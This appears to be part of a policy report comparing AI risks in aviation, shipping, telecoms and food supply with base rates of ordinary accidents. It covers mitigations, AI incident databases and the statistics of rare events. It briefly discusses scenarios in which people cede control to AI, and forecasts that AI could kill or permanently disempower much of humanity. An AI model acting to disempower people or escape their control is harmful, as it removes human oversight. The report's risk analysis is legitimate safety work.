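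If an attack disabled every large food distributor in Europe for two weeks, people could die, especially those who depend on deliveries or can't travel. Governments would probably ration food and use the army to move it, and farms, mills and warehouses would still be there. This would become a permanent collapse only if something also prevented repairs for months or years and kept other continents from helping. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and circumstances, so a disaster that is unbearable in one may be survivable in another.

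They don't estimate probabilities, so their analysis doesn't prove that the later steps are unlikely. They also describe a slower danger that needs no disaster. People could hand over so many decisions to AI that they eventually can't realistically take them back. An airline or phone company that can no longer run without AI would be a small step in that direction, and a reversible one as long as somebody still knows how to do the work.

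### Ways to limit the damage

**Separated control networks** make it harder for an attacker to get from an office computer to a valve. One effective way to separate them is a data diode, which physically allows information to travel in only one direction. A refrigeration plant can send its temperatures to head office through the diode, but neither head office nor an intruder there can send a command back. Separation also gives engineers more time to test patches, since attackers can't easily reach the flaws. Isolated networks can still be infected, however. The Stuxnet program, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, probably reached an isolated plant on a removable drive. Separation also makes remote repairs harder.

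Limits built into equipment, such as a cut-out that keeps a freezer from overheating, are most useful when the safe range hardly changes. They are much less useful for a rudder, because a hard turn to starboard may be essential one minute and disastrous the next. A ship therefore depends more on its crew, pilot and tugs.

**Staggered patching** can keep a faulty update from disabling both the main system and its backup. An operator can update the main system first and leave the backup on the old version, disconnected from the internet, until the new version has run for a while. Until then the backup still has the security flaw, so the operator should use it only if the main system fails.

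**Rules for AI in operational technology** mostly address systems that operators install themselves. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies in several other countries published four principles: operators should understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether the task needs it, test and govern it properly, and keep human oversight and a way for it to fail safely. The agencies are sceptical about letting language models make safety decisions. Their advice is sound but voluntary, and it would do little about an outside attacker or a bad patch for conventional software. Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which they call bounded deployment, in which an AI system has only the permissions and connections it needs, important actions require human approval, and changes are easy to undo.

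**Manual operation** is the oldest protection and may be the easiest to lose. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, electricity workers drove to substations and closed the breakers by hand, which largely explains why power returned within hours. A company without such workers would have had to wait until its computers were safe to use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on protecting vital services, also makes the general point that solutions will often come from outside cybersecurity.

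Staff need to practice manual operation and the use of backups under realistic conditions. Libnanews reports that three days after the ground stop, Democratic senators asked for real-world tests of the FAA's backup systems and of its procedures for undoing a change. A useful test would disconnect the main network at a quiet hour, without telling the staff exactly when, and measure how long they take to restore service.

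## Comparing AI scenarios with ordinary failures in numbers

AI has almost no accident record in these sectors, so estimates of what it might do rest mainly on judgement. The long record of ordinary failures provides a base rate, which is how often a kind of accident happens over many flights, voyages, meals or years. Anyone who expects AI to make a sector much more dangerous can use the base rate to work out how much harm AI would have to cause.

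### The yearly toll

Airlines have the best figures. IATA (2026), the trade association for most of the world's large airlines, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight of these accidents killed 394 people on board, about ten per million flights. The average for 2021 to 2025 was 198 deaths a year, or about six per million flights. Atlas Magazine's *IATA* (2026) gives 429 deaths for 2025 because it includes people outside the aircraft, such as 19 killed in the Air India crash in June.

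For ships, the *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025), from the EU's maritime safety agency, EMSA, reports that accidents killed 609 people from 2015 to 2024, about 61 a year. That figure covers only ships that fly an EU, Icelandic or Norwegian flag, sail in those countries' waters or otherwise concern them. The *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026), from the large insurer Allianz Commercial, covers the whole world but doesn't give a death toll.

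*Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) compiles the major telecom incidents that European regulators reported to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Users lost 1,743 million user hours in these incidents (the number of users affected multiplied by the hours they lost), or nearly four hours for each person in the EU.

The toll from unsafe food is far larger. WHO's *Unsafe food causes 866 million illnesses and 1.5 million deaths annually* (2026) gives the global totals, and CDC's *Estimates* puts US deaths from seven major germs at 931 a year.

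| Sector and source | Scope | Toll | Main causes | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, IATA | World, 2025 | 51 accidents, 394 deaths on board | Tail strikes, landing gear trouble, runway excursions and ground damage were most common | No test or military flights, no aircraft under 5,700 kg |
| Ships, Allianz Commercial | World, 2025, vessels over 100 gross tons | 2,818 incidents, 43 ships lost so far | Machinery 53%, collisions 9%, fire or explosion 8% | No deaths; late reports may add losses |
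| Ships, EMSA | Europe, 2024 | 2,659 accidents and incidents, 13 ships lost | Human action in 64.5% of accident events (2015–2024) | Few near misses; causes known only for investigated cases |
| Telecoms, Naydenov and colleagues | Europe, 2024 | 188 incidents, 1,743 million user hours | System failures 60%, human error 19%, nature 13%, malicious acts 8% | Major incidents only; no deaths |
| Food, WHO | World, 2021 | 866 million illnesses, 1.5 million deaths | Chemicals caused 73% of deaths, mostly arsenic and lead | Pesticide residues and many other hazards missing |
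| Food, CDC | US, 2019 | 9.9 million illnesses, 931 deaths | Salmonella caused the most deaths, norovirus the most illnesses | Only seven germs, six for illnesses |

### What the causes leave out

Allianz's 2026 review and its earlier *Maritime Trends to Watch 2025* (Allianz Commercial, 2025) evidently don't count the same ship losses. The earlier publication counted 681 total losses over ten years, and the 2026 review counts 905 over a period that starts and ends just one year later. Shifting the period by one year can't explain a gap that large. So although the review's total for 2025 is more than 50% higher than the 27 losses the earlier publication gives for 2024, the difference doesn't show that losses rose that much.

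The apparent two-thirds fall in American deaths from foodborne illness has a similar explanation. GAO's *Food Safety* (2025) explains that the CDC's 2011 estimate of more than 3,000 deaths covered a broader range of germs than the newer estimate.

The two shipping reports also rank causes differently. Allianz puts machinery first and EMSA puts people first, but both can be right because people's mistakes can make machinery fail. On the Dali, for example, a badly placed label kept a wire from making contact. EMSA's figure also comes only from investigated cases, and European authorities opened only 1,123 investigations for the 26,751 accidents and incidents reported in ten years. Near misses should outnumber accidents, but minor incidents make up only 15.5% of the reports, which suggests that crews don't report most of them.

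In telecoms, the failures most relevant to AI are faulty software changes and updates. They played a part in 14% of the incidents but about 30% of the user hours lost, or 515 million hours. If AI-written changes doubled the number of these faults, and each did the same amount of harm, the total hours lost would rise by about 30%. Attacks did much less damage, and nearly all of the hours lost to malicious acts came from arson, cable cutting and cable theft. It may be hard to tell whether this changes, because the EU has replaced its reporting rules. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency team, asks whether countries report incidents differently, and says ENISA's published data do not cover this.

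Most deaths from contaminated food have little to do with factory software. Arsenic and lead kill mainly by raising the risk of heart disease and cancer over many years. Even deaths from germs are rarely part of a known outbreak. Food Safety Magazine reports a CDC estimate that about 800 US outbreaks a year cause 15,000 illnesses and 20 deaths, which is about 2% of the 931 deaths from germs. An AI mistake that made scattered people ill could therefore go unnoticed, because nobody traces the food behind the other 98%.

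### What AI incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Its editors had added 148 in three months. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists about 19,500 incidents and hazards in its monitor, twelve times as many. The difference comes partly from the method, since the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*).

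Neither total is a count of people harmed by AI. As *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains, the AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so an allegation can be enough. The OECD's monitor also includes hazards, which may not have hurt anyone. One entry for 1 December 2026 covers warnings that advanced AI could cause asset values to collapse worldwide.

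The monitor also has an entry for an aircraft that landed safely. OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) describes how Garmin's Autoland landed a King Air near Denver and calls the software "AI-powered". Autoland is conventional automation, and it may have prevented a crash, so it would be wrong to count this entry as an AI accident in aviation.

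The databases contain little information about the four sectors. Researchers sorted part of the AI Incident Database by sector and placed 82 incidents under information and communication, 28 under transportation and storage, and six under accommodation and food service. Most of these incidents probably did not involve phone networks, airliners, ships or food factories. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the companies with the most incidents in the database were known for self-driving cars, social media, search engines, online shopping or advanced AI models. It concluded that such databases under-represent critical infrastructure.

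Under-reporting is probably a bigger problem than loose definitions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built from news coverage miss incidents nobody reported and over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a paper on India, attributes the shortage of reports about infrastructure to voluntary participation and weak incentives. Media attention raises the count, since journalists write up more incidents when AI is in the news. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), under-reporting probably outweighs this effect by a wide margin. The Kiro incident at Amazon supports that view, because the public learned of it only after employees talked to a newspaper.

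New laws will help less than one might expect. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but doesn't require authorities to collect them in one place or publish them. The California and New York laws cover only a few AI developers and the most serious incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues also explain that a rising count is hard to interpret because people may be reporting more incidents, more people may be using AI, or each use may have become more dangerous. Entries differ widely in how much harm they represent. In the AI Incident Database, they found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 about chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some described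 a single person and others a problem across many users.

They propose specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. For airliners, we could ask how many of the passenger flights on which learned software can change the flight path end in a fatal accident each year. The answer for 2026 is zero, but there are also almost no such flights.

### How little a clean record proves

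Nobody publishes the total hours that aircraft of any kind have flown with learned software able to change their path. Suppose, generously, that it is 10,000 hours without a serious accident. By the rule of three, the true accident rate could still be as high as 3 per 10,000 hours. At that rate, and with an average flight of two hours, the world's airlines would have about 23,000 accidents a year instead of 51.

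Even terrible software would probably have the same clean record. Ten thousand hours is about 5,000 flights, and IATA counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. At a hundred times that rate, the chance of a fatal accident in 5,000 flights would be about 9%.

Learned software would have to complete about 17 million flights without a fatal accident to support a claim that it is at least as safe as today's airlines. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each making four flights a day, would need nearly 60 years to complete that many.

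### How many deaths would double the airline toll

AI would have to cause about 198 deaths a year to double the recent average, or 394 to double the toll of 2025. The lower figure is roughly the toll of one full single-aisle airliner crashing every year.

Suppose learned software controls a share *s* of flights, and the other flights keep their ordinary death rate. The other flights then cause 1 − *s* times the old death toll. For the total to double, the software-controlled flights must cause 1 + *s* times the old toll, so their death rate per flight must be (1 + *s*)/*s* times the ordinary rate. The smaller the share of flights the software controls, the more dangerous it must be.

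| Share of flights under learned control | How many times as deadly they must be |
|---|---|
| 1% | 101 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 100% | 2 |

If learned software flew 1% of flights, even very bad software would be unlikely to double the number of deaths, and airlines would probably ground it first. If it flew 50% of flights, it would double deaths by being only three times as deadly as ordinary flying, and regulators might need several crashes to notice. Much of the present safety therefore comes from using learned software on so few flights.

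If learned software had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal airline crash in 2027, which is probably too high, and the crash killed 200 people, it would add an average of 0.02 deaths that year (200 ÷ 10,000). The chance would have to be about 10,000 times higher for AI to double the number of deaths from airline crashes. Estimates of rare events can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and sometimes a hundred, but a factor of 10,000 is hard to believe while the software isn't connected to the aircraft's controls.

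The first deadly crash of an AI-controlled aircraft may not appear in IATA's figures. Merlin's Cessna Caravan weighs about 4,000 kg fully loaded, which is below IATA's 5,700 kg minimum, and IATA also excludes test flights and military flights. Someone who looked only at the airline statistics could conclude, even after several crashes, that AI flying was safe.

### Accidents that automation prevents

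A fair comparison also has to count the accidents that AI prevents. The best measurements come from cars, because robotaxis have driven far more than learned software has flown aircraft. Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles driven by driverless Waymo cars with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, 2025).

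The researchers work for Waymo, so independent replication would be welcome, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The study covers too few miles to show how many lives the cars save. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. The result is also a weak guide to aircraft, since a car, unlike a plane in flight, can usually stop at the side of the road when its software can't handle a situation.

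In aviation, conventional automation has the better record. The US Air Force says a system that takes over when an F-16 is about to hit the ground has saved at least ten pilots, several of whom had passed out. The system has full control of the aircraft for a few seconds, which is acceptable partly because the pilot would otherwise almost certainly die.

Replacing ships' crews with software wouldn't prevent every accident that involves human action, and it could add others, because crews also repair equipment before it causes an accident. In an invented example, a fleet has 100 accidents a year, 65 caused by human action and 35 by equipment failures. The software prevents 60% of the accidents caused by human action, leaving 26. But without a crew to make repairs, accidents caused by equipment failures double to 70. The yearly total falls only from 100 to 96.

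Accident statistics hide this effect because they record people's mistakes and mostly leave out their successes. For example, the landings that controllers managed during the November ground stop will not appear in any accident database.

Automation can also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the kind of collision and pulled over to reach a safe state. That is usually sensible, but this time it dragged her about 20 feet.

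### Why averages mislead

Airlines had fewer accidents in 2025 than in 2024, but deaths on board rose by 61%, from 244 to 394. Two crashes, Air India 171 and the collision over Washington, accounted for more than 77% of the 2025 deaths. Without them the toll would have been 89, far below the 2024 total. Two crashes can change a year's toll this much, so it is a poor measure of whether flying became more dangerous.

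Losses from ordinary failures also vary widely in food and communications. Axios' *How Cyclospora cases compare to the biggest U.S. foodborne outbreaks* (2026) reports that contaminated Schwan's ice cream made about 224,000 people ill in 1994. At the CDC's average of 15,000 illnesses a year, all known US outbreaks together would take about 15 years to make that many people ill. In Europe, telecom users lost 3,906 million hours in 2023 and less than half as many in 2024, although regulators reported more incidents in 2024.

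Insurers often model such risks with a compound Poisson process, which treats the year's loss as the sum of the losses from a random number of events, each of random size. The average yearly loss is the average number of events multiplied by their average size, but the loss in a typical year may be far from that average.

Suppose a failure has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 100,000 people. On average, it would kill 100 people a year, about half the recent airline average. But it has a 95% chance (0.999⁵⁰) of not happening in 50 years, so 50 years of well-kept records would probably contain no deaths from it. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging future risks only by past ones.

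That is a good argument for studying AI disasters that haven't happened, but not for believing any particular scenario, because anyone can invent a disaster large enough to outweigh the toll of ordinary failures.

### Forecasts that give a probability

Gartner and the AI company insiders gave no probability for the failures they expect. The best-known forecasts that do give probabilities are about much larger disasters.

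In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions) and 80 experts in various fields. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at about 2%, and the median AI expert put it at about 12%.

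A 2% chance by 2100 that AI kills 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, is equivalent to about a one in 3,900 chance each year if spread evenly over 78 years. That averages more than 200,000 deaths a year, over a thousand times the toll from airline accidents. Whether AI is a bigger danger than ordinary accidents therefore depends almost entirely on whether one believes such forecasts.

These forecasts could overstate or understate the risk in these sectors. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about events decades away, and most ways of killing 800 million people have little to do with shipping or food refrigeration. But the participants also underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025.

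Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked a similar question of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. This isn't a forecast of accidents either, and disempowerment might not kill anyone.

A useful forecast for aviation would be much narrower, such as the chance that a scheduled airliner has a fatal accident in 2027 and that investigators name learned software as a cause in their final report. Even that question might never be answered, because many reports are not finished on time. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the accident reports due for 2019 to 2023, and only 19% in Africa. Forecasters should agree in advance on what to do if the report never appears.

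### Whether caution is keeping AI out

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI enters safety-critical work slowly, however fast the technology improves, because organisations have to change how they work, regulators require evidence, and complicated models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use.

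Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that AI will take control of dangerous equipment gradually. EASA's rules and the joint standard for AI in aircraft are unfinished, and IMO's code for autonomous ships is still voluntary. Special approvals let some projects go ahead anyway, but AI-controlled airliners are unlikely to arrive suddenly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits advisory tools less well. The FAA extended SMART nationwide before it had finished validating the tool, and AI-based monsoon forecasts already reach millions of Indian farmers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the FAA was cautious about what matters most, because SMART only makes recommendations. But managers may come to rely on those recommendations, and no regulator has to approve that change.

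The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI, and companies can keep using AI in the meantime. This delay strengthens the Carnegie Endowment's warning about infrastructure that depends on AI.

The argument is weakest where AI can cause harm without needing a regulator's approval. Engineers can use coding agents to change a cloud service the day they get access to them, and an airline may depend on that service without knowing who wrote the code. Criminals don't wait for certification either. A regulator can keep neural networks out of flight controls for ten years and still have no authority over AI used to find flaws in an airline's booking system.

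If regulators approved a learned system at Level A or B before 2030, that would be strong evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about aircraft. In communications, the indicator to watch is how many operators let AI change live networks without a second person's approval. Nobody publishes that number, and regulators could start by asking operators for it.
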